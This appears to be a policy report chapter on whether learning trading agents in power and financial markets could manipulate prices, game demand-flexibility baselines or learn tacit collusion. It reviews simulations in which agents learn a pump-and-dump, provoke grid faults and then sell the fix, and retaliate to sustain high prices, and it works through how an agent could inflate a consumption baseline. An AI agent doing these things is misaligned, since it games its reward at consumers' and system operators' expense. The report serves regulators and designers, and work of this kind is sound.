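Many agents, like the gas plant agent of Chen and colleagues, train on recorded prices that their offers cannot change. If the two-plant firm's agent asks for €89 when the recorded price is €50, the simulator records no sale from the second plant and no change in the first plant's revenue. The agent learns that asking for more than the market price earns nothing extra, although asking for €89 in the real auction would have nearly quadrupled the firm's profit.

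*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) describes a "manipulator" agent trained on hourly cryptocurrency prices. Despite its name, the agent could not move those prices with its trades, and its reward included a bonus for trading often. It learned to trade under that bonus, so the result is not evidence that agents discover manipulation.

The protection ends if the agent keeps learning after release. The real price responds to its offers, so its new data include its own effect on the market. The agent still has to try an unusual offer and detect its effect on the price. If prices vary by about €30 for other reasons and the offer moves them by €3, it takes roughly (2 × 30 ÷ 3)² = 400 independent trials to distinguish the effect from chance. An agent that trades every hour could make 400 trials in 17 days, but it would probably need longer because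 prices are correlated from one hour to the next.

Retraining on recent records carries a weaker form of the same risk, because those records include prices that the agent helped to set. A forecasting program could learn that high offers by the firm tend to accompany high prices. The number of firms that let agents learn in live markets is unknown, but *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that market participants increasingly experiment with learned bidding.

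### A learned pump-and-dump

The most direct test of the idea comes from finance. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, built a simulated market for a single asset in which manipulation can pay, and tested whether a reinforcement learner would find it. At each of 21 steps the agent buys or sells a volume *v*, which is negative for a sale. Two equations govern prices:

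new market price = old price + θ × sign(v) × |v|^δ + random noise

price the agent pays or receives = old price + κ × v

The agent's trades move the market price permanently, by an amount that depends on θ and δ. The κ term is a temporary cost that makes large orders more expensive. The agent must start and end with no holdings, so it cannot profit just by holding an asset that rises in price.

Manipulation is possible because Tsaknaki and colleagues set δ to 0.1. A trade twenty times as large then moves the price only about 1.35 times as far (20^0.1). Suppose θ is 1 and κ is 0.3, in euros, and the price starts at €70 per MWh. An agent that buys 1 MWh twenty times raises the price to €90 and pays an average of €79.80 per MWh. It then sells all 20 MWh at once for 90 − 0.3 × 20 = €84 per MWh, making a total profit of €84. This is a pump-and-dump, in which a trader pushes up a price by buying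 and then sells at the higher price.

The learner used two neural networks, one to choose the volume and one to estimate the reward that would follow. It observed only its holdings, the time and the price, and it trained on 500 simulated trading periods. A rival strategy started with the correct equations but had to estimate the parameters θ, κ and δ from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. An optimiser then calculated the best trades. Two further strategies used the true parameter values. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested each strategy on 1,000 new simulations at three levels of volatility.

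| Average profit, in units of 0.0001 | High volatility | Medium volatility | Low volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent | 11 | 5* | 5* |
| Estimated values, 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Estimated values, 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| True values, optimiser | 48 | 25 | 23* |
| True values, one buying and one selling speed | 32 | 14 | 13* |

An asterisk marks an average that differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. The rows with estimated values show averages over 100 repetitions of the experiment, so they have no single test result.

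With 500 samples each, the learner did better than the optimiser at every level of volatility, because errors in the estimates led the optimiser into losing trades. With 5,000 samples, the optimiser did better at low volatility. The learner's profits were steady but small, about a fifth of what the optimiser earned with the true values.

The high-volatility case matters most for real markets, because Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. No method made a statistically significant profit in this case. The manipulation was still profitable on average, since volatility does not appear in their formula for expected profit, but price noise made the profit hard to detect. If the learned strategy's true average profit was 0.0005, as at the lower volatilities, it would take about 30,000 round trips to distinguish it from luck.

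The simulation also steered the agent towards the manipulative strategy. The agent had to close its position at the end, and the reward formula, as printed, adds the price times the volume whenever the agent buys, although a purchase costs money. Buying therefore earns the highest reward at any single step. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent learned to sell first instead. So the experiment shows that training can produce a profitable manipulative strategy, but it is weaker evidence that the agent found the link between its early purchases and its later selling price.

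The choice of δ also matters, because at 0.9 the paper's formula for the strategy with one buying speed and one selling speed gives a position so close to zero that it earns practically nothing.

### Which assumptions hold for electricity

Continuous intraday trading resembles this model in some ways. An agent can buy power for delivery at 18:00 and resell it until trading closes. Firms without physical assets have to resell it because they cannot use it. Other traders may also read a series of purchases as a sign of scarcity and raise their prices.

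A permanent effect on the price is less plausible. If an agent pushes the price for 18:00 from €70 to €90, the owner of an idle gas plant with costs of €75 has a reason to sell, which pushes the price back down. The effect is likely to last longer on evenings when few plants are idle, or just before trading closes, when a slow plant can no longer start. Electricity prices are volatile, which makes a small effect harder to learn, but thin order books may make the effect larger. The study cannot show whether volatility or thin order books matter more.

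The day-ahead auction does not fit the model at all. Everyone trades at once, so nobody can buy in small pieces and then sell in the same auction. An offer changes the price only if it changes where the supply and demand curves cross. The effect can then be large, as in the jump from €50 to €89, and the firm profits from it immediately on its other plants. An agent can learn this without a sequence of deceptive trades if the firm's portfolio is large enough.

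### What agents learn in simulated power markets

Researchers have built many simulated electricity markets in which generators learn to bid. In *A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets* (2026), each company owns one generating unit, and its agent chooses bids to maximise profit. The market operator then clears the market within the limits of the power lines. *Learning Stability of Replay-Based Co-Optimization for Transmission Expansion under Strategic Bidding* (2026) uses a similar design for a day-ahead market.

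A trading agent can learn to exploit grid congestion. Suppose a city needs 100 MWh, the line into it carries 60 MWh, and one local plant has to supply the other 40 MWh. If the plant's costs are €50 per MWh and its agent discovers that it still sells everything at €300 per MWh, it makes a profit of €10,000, compared with nothing if it sold at cost. This is market power rather than manipulation, because the offer is open and truthful and the plant can charge that price only because the city needs its output.

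These designs cannot show whether an agent would discover deception. The agents choose only bid prices, so they cannot place and cancel false orders. A company with a single unit also has no second plant that would profit if it withheld the first. During training, the network that evaluates each agent's bids also receives every other agent's observations and bids, which a real firm would not have.

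Tsaknaki and colleagues describe two studies of financial markets that come closer to deception. In 2016, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues gave an agent spoofing as one of its options, and the agent learned when to use it. In 2020, Mizuta found that a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by selection and random variation, discovered a pump-and-dump by itself in an artificial market where other traders followed trends.

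The clearest case in electricity is a 2021 simulation by Wolgast, Veith and Nieße, *Towards reinforcement learning for vulnerability analysis in power-economic systems*. They trained an agent to look for weaknesses in a local market for reactive power, which grid operators use to control voltage. The agent controlled some electricity consumption and learned to push the grid outside its permitted limits, then sell the remedy. This is much closer to manipulation than bidding high, because the agent caused the problem it was paid to fix.

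Real markets offer similar opportunities. In Great Britain the wholesale price is the same everywhere, even when the lines out of Scotland are full. A Scottish battery may then sell power that the lines cannot carry, and the National Energy System Operator (NESO) has to stop it from delivering. Suppose a battery would normally sell 50 MWh in the evening at £60/MWh. If it first sells that energy in the afternoon at £40/MWh and NESO stops the delivery, it might keep the £40, pay NESO £20 for the energy it did not deliver, and still sell that energy in the evening at £60. It would gain an extra £20/MWh, or £1,000 in total, by planning a delivery that it expected NESO to cancel.

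*Repetitive Re-trading (RRT) by electricity storage in transmission constraint periods* (2026), from the energy regulator Ofgem, allows a battery to resell energy after NESO has stopped it, even several times in a day. It does not allow the battery to schedule an otherwise uneconomic delivery in order to worsen congestion and profit from being stopped. Ofgem specifically tells firms to make sure that their algorithms do not move deliveries into periods when they are likely to be stopped, which an agent rewarded for total profit would have an incentive to do.

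NESO estimates that repeated reselling cost about £99 million in the financial year 2025/26, up from £64 million the year before. The rules permit this conduct, and the figures are not evidence of learned manipulation. Pumped-storage plants account for about 80% of the cost over the two years. Of the cost from batteries, 77% comes from units that also have contracts to provide other services to NESO, and those contracts may oblige them to discharge.

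A loss in one market and a profit in another does not prove manipulation. Modo Energy reports a month in which British batteries earned the equivalent of £44,000 per MW a year in the wholesale market and lost £17,000 in NESO's balancing market. They were buying energy in the balancing market and selling it in the wholesale market, so the cost was recorded in one and the revenue in the other.

### Raising the baseline

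An agent can also profit by distorting a measurement. Britain's Demand Flexibility Service pays households to use less electricity than usual when the grid is short of power. Nobody can measure what a household would have used, so the service relies on a baseline calculated from past consumption. *All about that baseline* (Grimwood, 2026) describes the standard method, in which the weekday baseline is average use in the same period over the last ten eligible weekdays.

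Suppose a household normally takes 2 kWh from the grid in the hour from 7 pm. When NESO asks for a reduction, its battery supplies those 2 kWh, and the household earns credit for them. If an agent then charges the battery with an extra 2 kWh at 7 pm on ten ordinary weekdays, the baseline rises to 4 kWh. At the next request the household again takes nothing from the grid, but it receives credit for 4 kWh because the reduction is measured from the baseline that the agent raised.

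If electricity costs 15p per kWh more at 7 pm than at night, charging 2 kWh a day at 7 pm instead of at night for ten days costs an extra 10 × 2 × £0.15 = £3. At a payment of £1 per kWh, a single request brings in only £2 more, so the trick loses money. But days with requests do not count towards the average, so the baseline stays high if several requests come close together. Three requests would bring in £6 more for the same £3 cost.

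An agent can learn this only if its training connects the cost of charging at 7 pm with a payment that may come two weeks later. If the training treats each day separately, the charging looks like a loss. An optimiser that plans several weeks ahead and contains the baseline formula could find the strategy without any learning.

Lucy Yu, the UK government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, led the independent review *AI deployment in electricity networks* (2026), published in September. According to her *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026), the work drew on more than 80 survey responses, four roundtables and more than 40 interviews. The 2 and 4 kWh are illustrative, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Bloomberg, describes the same tactic from the review in *英国拉响警报* (2026), with algorithms that anticipate a request at 7 pm and run heat pumps or batteries harder at that hour on earlier days. The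 site's headline presents AI as already doing this. The passages it quotes from the review treat gaming by people as a fact, but say only that AI can exploit such rules quickly, continuously and on a large scale. They do not report that an agent has been caught raising a baseline.

People have gamed the service. Its first version adjusted the baseline for electricity use earlier on the same day, so some households deliberately used as much as they could in the hours before a request. One user quoted by Utility Week claimed to earn about £220 per session while spending around £45 on electricity. Participants shared the method on online forums, as Grimwood reports, and NESO removed the adjustment. The incentive was strong enough for people to discover the method by themselves, so a capable agent with the right training would probably discover it too.

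### What would prevent it

The designer can penalise manipulation in the reward, but must first define what counts as manipulation. If the agent loses reward for cancelling a large buy order within one second of a sale, it may learn to wait two seconds. A broader approach is to calculate the reward so that the agent cannot benefit from its own effect on the price. In the two-plant example, the simulator would value all sales at €50, the price when the firm offers everything at cost. Raising the second plant's offer to €89 would then earn no extra reward.

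Under that rule, an agent never experiences its own effect on prices, so it also won't learn that buying 20 MWh at once is expensive. The designer can deal with this by counting the price movements the agent causes when they hurt it and ignoring them when they help it. This needs a simulator that can calculate what the price would have been without the agent's action, which is fairly easy for an auction and much harder for continuous trading.

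Firms can also test whether a trained agent commits known abuses. The most informative test compares two simulations that differ only in whether the abuse pays. If a household's agent uses 4 kWh at 7 pm when past use determines the baseline, but 2 kWh when the baseline is fixed, it was using the extra electricity to raise the baseline. Firms don't need to interpret the neural network to run this test, but it can only detect abuses they already know about, and they have to repeat it if the agent keeps learning.

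To look for unknown abuses, a firm or regulator needs a simulated market that reacts to the agent. An agent can also learn to manipulate in such a market, as the agent of Wolgast and colleagues did. It is safer to search for weaknesses with one agent that is never released, and to train a separate trading agent with a reward that excludes gains from its own influence on the market.

Changing the payment rule removes the incentive for everyone, including people and agents that nobody has tested, but a partial change can leave other ways to profit. After NESO removed the same-day adjustment, households could no longer profit by using more electricity just before a request, but they could still profit by raising their ten-day average. Averaging over 40 weekdays would increase the cost of doing this from £3 to £12, but the average would follow the seasons more slowly and misjudge honest households.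 A comparison with similar households outside the scheme would be harder to game, because the agent does not control those households' consumption.

The wholesale market has further weaknesses. Companies that sell customers' reductions there can trigger events themselves, and Elizabeth Allkins, a consultant whom Grimwood interviewed, points out that one could trigger a trivial event just to keep a day of low use out of the average. Only requests from the system operator should therefore exclude a day. These companies may also submit their own baselines if they follow good industry practice. An unnamed source told Grimwood that Axle Energy's baselines were three times its customers' metered use over two weeks in July 2026. Axle replied that some of its sites generate and store their own power, which reduces what they draw from the grid. Metered totals alone are not enough to determine which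 explanation is right.

Ofgem expects that limiting what batteries behind congested lines earn from being stopped will not end repeated reselling, because selling still pays whenever the national price is positive. One option it describes is to schedule each unit for a longer period, in line with what the grid can carry, instead of correcting its schedule every half-hour.

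## Can separate agents keep prices high without an agreement?

The two-plant firm in the previous section can raise the price by itself because it owns so much of the capacity. Smaller sellers can raise it only if several of them hold back at the same time. If they agree to do so, they form a cartel. In tacit collusion they get the same result without an agreement, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. People have done this without software. In Perth, according to research that AEMC's staff cite, petrol retailers followed price increases led by BP and raised their margins by up to 57% between 2010 and 2015. Learning agents might arrive at the same behaviour by trial and error, without their owners intending it or noticing.

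### How retaliation can hold a price up

Whether a price is too high depends on the benchmark. In the competitive benchmark, every seller offers its power at cost, and the price equals the cost of the last plant needed to meet demand. A price above this level does not prove collusion, because it may come from market power, like that of the local plant behind the congested line in the previous section. Tacit collusion, unlike market power, requires repeated dealings with rivals, because without them nothing stops each seller from undercutting the rest.

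Suppose two generators meet in the same market every hour. Each earns €5,000 an hour if they compete and €10,000 if both keep their offers high. If one undercuts the other, it sells more and earns €15,000 in that hour, but from then on its rival competes and both earn €5,000. Let δ be the weight that a seller puts on profit one hour later, compared with profit now. In thousands of euros, its two options are worth

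keep the price high: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

undercut: 15 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping the price high is at least as good if 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 5δ, which gives δ ≥ 0.5. For any three profits the condition is

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

This condition is harder to meet with more sellers. If *n* equal sellers share the collusive profit, one seller can take all of it for a round by undercutting the others, and competition reduces profits to zero, then the minimum δ is 1 − 1/*n*. This gives 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten.

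Retaliation also has to come soon enough. If the rival takes *k* rounds to react, the undercutter earns €15,000 in each of them and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. A company that discounts profits at 10% a year would meet it even if retaliation took seven years, so owners are almost always patient enough. For a learning agent, the designer chooses δ. At the common setting of 0.99 per round, retaliation has to start within 68 rounds, or less than six hours in a five-minute market.

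Meeting the condition means only that a high price can last once it exists. The sellers still have to reach that price without communicating, and they have to tell whether a later fall in price came from a rival's cut or from high wind output.

### Why Australia's market looks vulnerable

AEMC's staff argue that the National Electricity Market has most of the features that help sellers keep prices high without an agreement. A megawatt-hour is the same whichever plant produces it, so sellers compete almost entirely on price. Consumers hardly react to the wholesale price, so sellers lose few sales when it rises. New plants are expensive, need land near power lines and can take more than three years to connect. The ten largest generating companies produced nearly 80% of the market's electricity in 2023. A tacit understanding is hard to sustain among ten firms, but far fewer of them compete for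 the same customers when the lines between regions are full.

Sellers also interact often. Since 2021 the market has settled payments every five minutes instead of every thirty, which AEMC counts as a rise from 48 interactions a day to 288. This count somewhat overstates the change, because AEMO was already dispatching plants every five minutes.

Finally, sellers know a great deal about each other. AEMO publishes forecasts and data on network limits, and some firms analyse these so thoroughly that a generator can virtually see its rivals' dispatch targets for the rest of the day. It can also see how each of its own rebids would change those targets. For a fee, AEMO gives firms access to an offline copy of the dispatch program to test bids.

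AEMC worries most about a strategy of many small steps. Suppose a generator sells 100 MWh at AU$60 per MWh, with costs of AU$50 per MWh, and then prices 10 MWh too high for anyone to buy. If its rivals do nothing, its profit falls from AU$1,000 to AU$900. If they all do the same and the market price rises to AU$75, its profit rises to AU$2,250. An agent can try this many times because each failed attempt loses little compared with the possible gain.

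Hedging contracts are the most important limit on generators' incentive to keep prices high, because they fix the price of much of their output in advance. Suppose a generator produces 100 MWh at a cost of AU$60 per MWh and sells it at AU$80 per MWh, for a profit of AU$2,000. If all sellers hold back a tenth of their output and the price rises to AU$95, its profit rises to 90 × 35 = AU$3,150. But if it had fixed the price of 80 MWh at AU$80 per MWh, it must pay its contract partners 80 × 15 = AU$1,200. That leaves it with AU$1,950, which is less than the AU$2,000 it would have made at the lower price.

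AEMC expects this protection to weaken if high prices last. Old contracts expire, new ones reflect the higher price, and buyers may sign fewer of them. The market also caps prices, but at AU$23,200 per MWh the cap would hardly restrain sellers who raise an ordinary evening price from AU$100 to AU$150. Consumers who cut their use when prices rise would restrain them, but AEMC says little demand responds to price so far.

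AEMC also thinks that paying every seller the same clearing price makes collusion less likely than paying each seller its own bid. But *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) cites a 2003 paper by the economist Natalia Fabra on how repeated auctions with a single price can weaken the incentive to undercut. When one seller's high offer sets the price for everybody, the others already sell everything they have at that price, so only the seller with the high offer has any reason to cut it.

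AEMC published the research in September 2025, but its staff had completed it more than a year earlier, before most of the country's large batteries existed. According to AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026), battery capacity grew from 2.2 GW to 6.1 GW during 2025, the largest companies' share of output fell, and trading in exchange-listed hedging contracts reached a record. Competition remains weaker in the evening and overnight, when the market often cannot meet demand without its largest sellers, especially in Queensland. AEMC's staff listed conditions that favour collusion but did not search the bids for evidence of it.

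### Four agents on a simulated grid

The most thorough test for electricity so far is a simulation in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Jakub Seredyński and Georgios Tsaousoglou, August 2026). Four generators of 35 to 42 MW sell into a grid with seven nodes. In each round they submit offers, and a program finds the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line. Each node has its own price, which reflects the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there.

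A learning agent bids for each generator. It chooses a single number, β, between 0 and 4,000, and the software turns this into offers for 12 equal slices of the plant's capacity:

offer for a slice = true cost + β × (share of capacity reached at the middle of the slice)

When β is 0, the plant offers its power at cost. When β is 100 and the cost is €20 per MWh, it offers the first slice at about €24 per MWh and the last at about €116. After each round, the agent sees its own sales and profit and the price at every node, but never the other agents' bids.

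Seredyński and Tsaousoglou created 18 market settings by combining three levels of demand, three degrees of difference between the plants' costs, and a grid with or without limits on its lines. They trained the agents for 100,000 rounds in each setting and measured the last 10,000, after the agents had stopped exploring. They compared prices with those that would result if every plant bid its true cost.

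Prices were only modestly above this benchmark without line limits but much higher with them, especially when demand was high and the plants had similar costs. The sizes of the plants help explain this. Together they can produce 157 MW, and demand never exceeds 96 MW, so an unlimited grid can meet demand without any one of them, but when a line is full, a particular plant can become necessary.

High prices alone could therefore result from market power. To look for collusion, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou picked the three most suspicious settings, all with line limits. In these, the agents' behaviour had settled, they were not simply bidding the maximum, and at least one could have earned more in the short run by changing its offer. The researchers then ran three tests on each setting.

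In the punishment test, the researchers forced one agent to maximize its immediate profit. If the others were colluding, they should cut their offers to make this unprofitable, then later return to high prices. In the shortsight test, they retrained all the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit, which should make collusion much harder to learn. In the best-response test, the agents took turns choosing the most profitable offer at that moment. If they had been colluding, the first agent to choose this way should gain initially, then end up worse off than before as competition spreads.

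| | Low demand, large cost differences | Low demand, medium cost differences | Medium demand, large cost differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forced deviation** | The other agents retaliated, then relented | Two of the other three clearly retaliated | No clear retaliation |
| **Forced deviation after shortsighted training** | Retaliation disappeared | Retaliation disappeared | Still none |
| **Repeated best responses** | Early gains, then generally lower profits | Early gains, then lower profits for every agent | No such pattern |
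| **Interpretation** | Consistent with tacit collusion | Consistent with tacit collusion | Market power |

In the middle column, the agent that hardly reacted may have been free-riding. Retaliation costs money, and the other two could punish the deviator without its help.

### How much of the high price was collusion?

In the shortsight test, some agents without memory or foresight bid more than before and some bid less, although Seredyński and Tsaousoglou had expected lower prices. The retaliation did disappear, because an agent without memory cannot detect that a rival has deviated, and one that ignores the future gains nothing from a costly punishment.

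Seredyński and Tsaousoglou find it plausible that prices stayed high because the lines were still full. A plant that its neighbours cannot do without earns more by bidding high in every round, even without memory or a threat of retaliation. They counted the test as passed in both low-demand settings because the retaliation had disappeared, although it failed by their original expectation of lower prices. If prices stay about as high when nobody can retaliate, retaliation probably did little to keep them high.

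Poor learning may also partly explain the high bids. The best-response test had identified offers that would have earned more immediately, and an agent designed to maximize only current-round profit should choose them. The shortsighted agents still bid high, possibly because some of them had not discovered the better offers.

The conditions were also favourable to collusion. Demand and costs stayed the same for all 100,000 rounds, so only a change in another agent's bid could explain a drop in the price. In a real market, more wind could also explain it. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou adapted the grid from an earlier study designed to make strong collusion possible, and they tested only the three most suspicious settings. Two passes out of three therefore don't show how common collusion would be.

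The agents did not communicate when they bid, but like the agents in the previous section's simulated power markets, they trained on joint market information. Competing firms would not share such information, though a vendor that served several of them might use it.

The experiment showed that agents can learn to punish a price cut and then forgive it, even when they are not told to collude and cannot see one another's bids. But the higher prices came at least partly from congestion.

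### Earlier experiments and their critics

The idea that programs could learn this behaviour became prominent with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello. They let simple programs set prices in a simulated market with a few sellers. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each situation. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and had no prior information about the market.

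Critics have objected that such programs learn slowly. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel analysed the algorithm in detail in 2022 and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Learning speed matters in electricity too, because the 100,000 rounds of the Danish experiment correspond to 347 days of five-minute intervals, or more than eleven years of hourly prices, and no power market stays unchanged for that long.

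A firm can avoid the wait by training its agent in a simulator, but the agent then meets rivals it has never trained with. In a 2022 paper, Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn found that collusion learned in training consistently broke down when the agents played in a new environment, unless the designer had restricted the strategies they could use.

The other main criticism is that the benchmark can mistake poor learning for collusion. An earlier electricity study, by Danial Esmaeili Aliabadi and Katrina Chan (2022), treated agents as colluding if each earned more than it would in any Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no seller can gain by changing its own offer alone. Agents can also earn that much because they have learned badly, which Ibrahim Abada, Xavier Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov (2024) called "collusion by mistake". When they made Q-learning programs explore more thoroughly,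 the programs competed harder, and some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the ones that seemed to collude. In 2023, Abada and Lambin had likewise found that agents running simulated batteries quickly reached seemingly collusive decisions because they had explored too little. On this view, better agents could bring prices down. The retaliation in the Danish experiment is harder to dismiss as a mistake, so testing how agents behave is more informative than measuring their profits.

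Language models might need far fewer rounds, since their training already covers price wars. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), cites simulations by Sara Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents built on language models reached prices above the competitive level, and the wording of their instructions made a difference. It also cites Jussi Keppo and colleagues (2026), who found that more agents, and more varied ones, can reduce the risk.

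*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), however, found that groups mixing different models were not always less prone to collusion. In its experiments, five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded an unspecified metal for 30 rounds. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, while pressure to make more profit made it start sooner and become stronger. Messages between sellers come close to an explicit agreement, so the messaging result has little bearing on agents that only see prices. None of these experiments simulated an electricity market.

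### What real electricity markets show

There is no documented case of separate agents learning to collude in a real electricity market. If it were common among battery agents, Australia would be a good place to look, because batteries increasingly set the price there. Heynes (2026), in *‘One market into many’*, reports that they did so 16.3% of the time in 2025, up from about 1% in 2021. According to Energy-Storage.News' *Australia’s battery storage fleet triples daily load-shifting*, the figure was 32% by early 2026, and the average price was AU$73 per MWh, 12% lower than a year before.

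The June quarter of 2026 then had the lowest average price for that time of year since 2020, according to AEMO's *Renewables, batteries continue to reshape energy markets* (2026). Batteries profit from the gap between their buying and selling prices. Energy-Storage.News' *NEM battery price spreads fall 85% in a year* puts that gap at AU$51 per MWh in the same quarter, which implies about AU$340 a year earlier. Sellers who were successfully keeping prices high together would have been unlikely to let their margin fall this far.

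Batteries were only part of the reason prices fell. AEMO also reports record renewable output and, in *Quarterly Energy Dynamics Q2 2026* (2026), lower evening demand due to mild weather and home batteries. More recently, Leitch (2026), in *Batteries start to drive up midday prices*, found that midday prices had risen from around zero to AU$25–30 per MWh over 30 days, which outweighed the fall in the evening peak. This rise is not a sign of collusion either, since batteries competing to buy cheap solar power will push its price up.

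Average prices cannot show whether sellers colluded, because prices might have fallen further without collusion. AER examined how sellers' offers changed with market conditions and found no sustained market power across the market as a whole, but it did find some behaviour that conditions do not fully explain. When supply was tight in New South Wales in 2025, batteries whose owners also had other plants offered less capacity at low prices than batteries whose owners did not. High prices raise the earnings of those other plants, so this points to ordinary market power. AER names collusion as a risk of automated rebidding, but a multi-year review of market power would probably miss collusion that was small or brief.

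Eschenbaum examines whether batteries with different owners hold back for each other's benefit if they use the same bidding software. The data cover 52 Australian batteries from April 2025 to February 2026. Eschenbaum linked 42 of them to a software provider, mostly from public statements and company filings. Two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, run about two-thirds of those batteries' capacity.

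The method is to change one battery's offer and recalculate the market. Eschenbaum took evening intervals in which a battery had priced some capacity just above the clearing price, moved part of it down so that it would sell, and left every other bid alone. The calculation gives the owner's extra profit, after subtracting the value of the energy used up. It also gives the loss to other firms' batteries on the same software, which now receive a lower price. If a battery is bidding sensibly, then on average

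owner's gain + λ × change in the profit of other owners' batteries on the same software ≤ 0

λ is the weight that an owner appears, from its bids, to give those other owners' profits. Suppose the change would earn the owner AU$50 and cost the others AU$60. An owner with λ = 0 forgoes AU$50 by not making the change. Holding back makes sense only if λ is at least 50/60, or about 0.83.

Eschenbaum's estimates of λ were close to 1 when one provider's software controlled roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced near the clearing price. Eschenbaum found no sign of the effect below 30%, and could not test for it above 70% because there were too few separate owners. To check whether any group of batteries would give the same result, Eschenbaum built 500 comparison groups of similar size from batteries on other software, and none explained the bids as well.

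The main alternative explanation is that owners had private reasons to hold back, such as wear on the battery. Eschenbaum calculated that such a hidden cost would have to be at least AU$16 per MWh to explain the behaviour of Tesla's product, and in two ranges of market share no cost would be enough. The case against Fluence's product is weaker, since a cost of AU$8 would be enough in one range and AU$11 in another. AU$11 is about the largest shift in estimated energy values that Eschenbaum found when varying the calculation.

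The estimated cost to consumers is AU$5.5 million a year. This adds roughly 0.04% to what buyers pay, which is about AU$14 billion a year at AU$73 per MWh and the average demand of 21,700 MW that AEMO reports. The effect could grow with the number of batteries.

This is the best evidence so far that automated bidding has softened competition in a power market, but it does not show separate agents learning to collude, because the same software bids for both rivals. The study does not show how the software comes to hold back, and a program that optimised several clients' batteries together would do so without learning anything. AEMC also cites a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by 9% on average after stations adopted pricing algorithms, and by 29% where two stations had a local market to themselves. The algorithms raised margins, but this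 doesn't prove that they learned to collude.

### Changing the market to make collusion harder

Detecting collusion between agents is difficult, and it is unclear whether competition law covers it, so AEMC's staff put more faith in changing the market itself. One change they want is for AEMO to release only the information that sellers need to bid efficiently, and nothing that reveals how much a rival can store or generate. For example, AEMO could delay the release of past bids and publish only the network limits that currently matter.

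Australia did the opposite in July 2025, when AEMO began to publish how much energy each region's batteries held in the latest five-minute interval, and each battery's own level the next day. Eschenbaum's results suggest that this had both good and bad effects. Batteries bid more accurately after the change. A simple adjustment to a battery's energy offers would have earned it at least a dollar more in 8.8% of the sampled cases, down from 21.7% before. But the timing of rebids also became more similar among batteries in the same region that used the same software, with the correlation rising from 0.22 to 0.35. The battery fleet was growing quickly at the time, so the reform may not account for all of either change.

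Publishing bids a day late would in theory make high prices much harder to sustain for agents with δ at 0.99. Profit a day (288 rounds) away counts for only about 6% of profit now, far less than the 50% needed in the example with two generators. But the agents in the Danish experiment retaliated without seeing any bids, using only prices, which a market cannot hide from its sellers. A delay would therefore probably not be very effective. It is still better than permanent secrecy, which would have made Eschenbaum's study impossible because it relied on public bids.

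Easier entry has stronger support. Collusion requires more patience when there are more sellers, and more sellers lower prices even if nobody was colluding. AEMC suggests simpler planning rules, cheaper grid connections and more capacity on the lines between regions, among other measures. More line capacity would also have removed much of the agents' market power in the Danish experiment. The many batteries added recently suggest that entry works, but mostly in the evening. AER expects the most advanced new projects to help less overnight, when there is no sun and batteries may already be empty.

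New owners also add less competition than it seems if they all buy the same software. In Queensland and Victoria, Eschenbaum finds that concentration among batteries is more than twice as high when measured by software provider instead of by owner. A regulator that wants new entrants to prevent collusion should therefore count software providers as well as owners.

Responsive demand makes collusion less profitable. Suppose sellers with costs of AU$60 per MWh sell 1,000 MWh at AU$80, for a profit of AU$20,000. If they raise the price to AU$100 and buyers don't react, they earn AU$40,000. If buyers cut their purchases by 30%, the sellers earn AU$28,000, and at 60% they earn AU$16,000, less than they started with. Few households could reduce their use that much at dinner time, but they could move some of it. The AER recommends shifting water heating, pool pumps and car charging into the sunny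 hours. Like entry, shifting demand is worthwhile whether or not agents ever collude.

Limits on rebidding are the most doubtful remedy because many rebids are useful. For example, the operator can learn from a rebid that a battery is nearly empty. The number of rebids in the market rose from 5.4 million in 2020 to 73 million in 2025. The concern behind the limits is still justified, even without learning agents. According to the AER, rebids by coal plants drove up prices between May and August 2024, which triggered a temporary price cap in New South Wales.

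A mild limit would also do little against retaliation. If sellers could change their bids only once an hour, a rival would respond after 12 five-minute rounds instead of one. At δ = 0.99, profit that far ahead still counts for 89% of profit now. Bringing that weight below 50% would require freezing bids for almost six hours, and in that time a power station can fail or a battery run flat. Eschenbaum found the restraint most visible in rebids made within 15 minutes of dispatch. However, forecasts are most accurate and the test works best in that period, so the finding does not show that banning late rebids would end the restraint.

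## Could automated trading disturb the balancing of the grid?

When an agent sells a battery's energy for 18:00, the battery has to discharge at 18:00. Trades therefore change how much power flows onto the grid, and the system operator has to respond within seconds or minutes. The main worry is that many agents will react to the same price in the same way and turn a small shortage into a large surplus.

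### How a trade changes the grid

Suppose a trader that owns no plant expects Britain to be short of electricity in the half-hour from 18:00. It buys 50 MWh at £90 per MWh, and a gas plant raises its output to supply them. The trader consumes nothing, so it has a surplus of 50 MWh, for which it receives the imbalance price. If that price is £140 per MWh, the trader earns £2,500, and the shortfall that the system operator, NESO, must cover is 50 MWh smaller.

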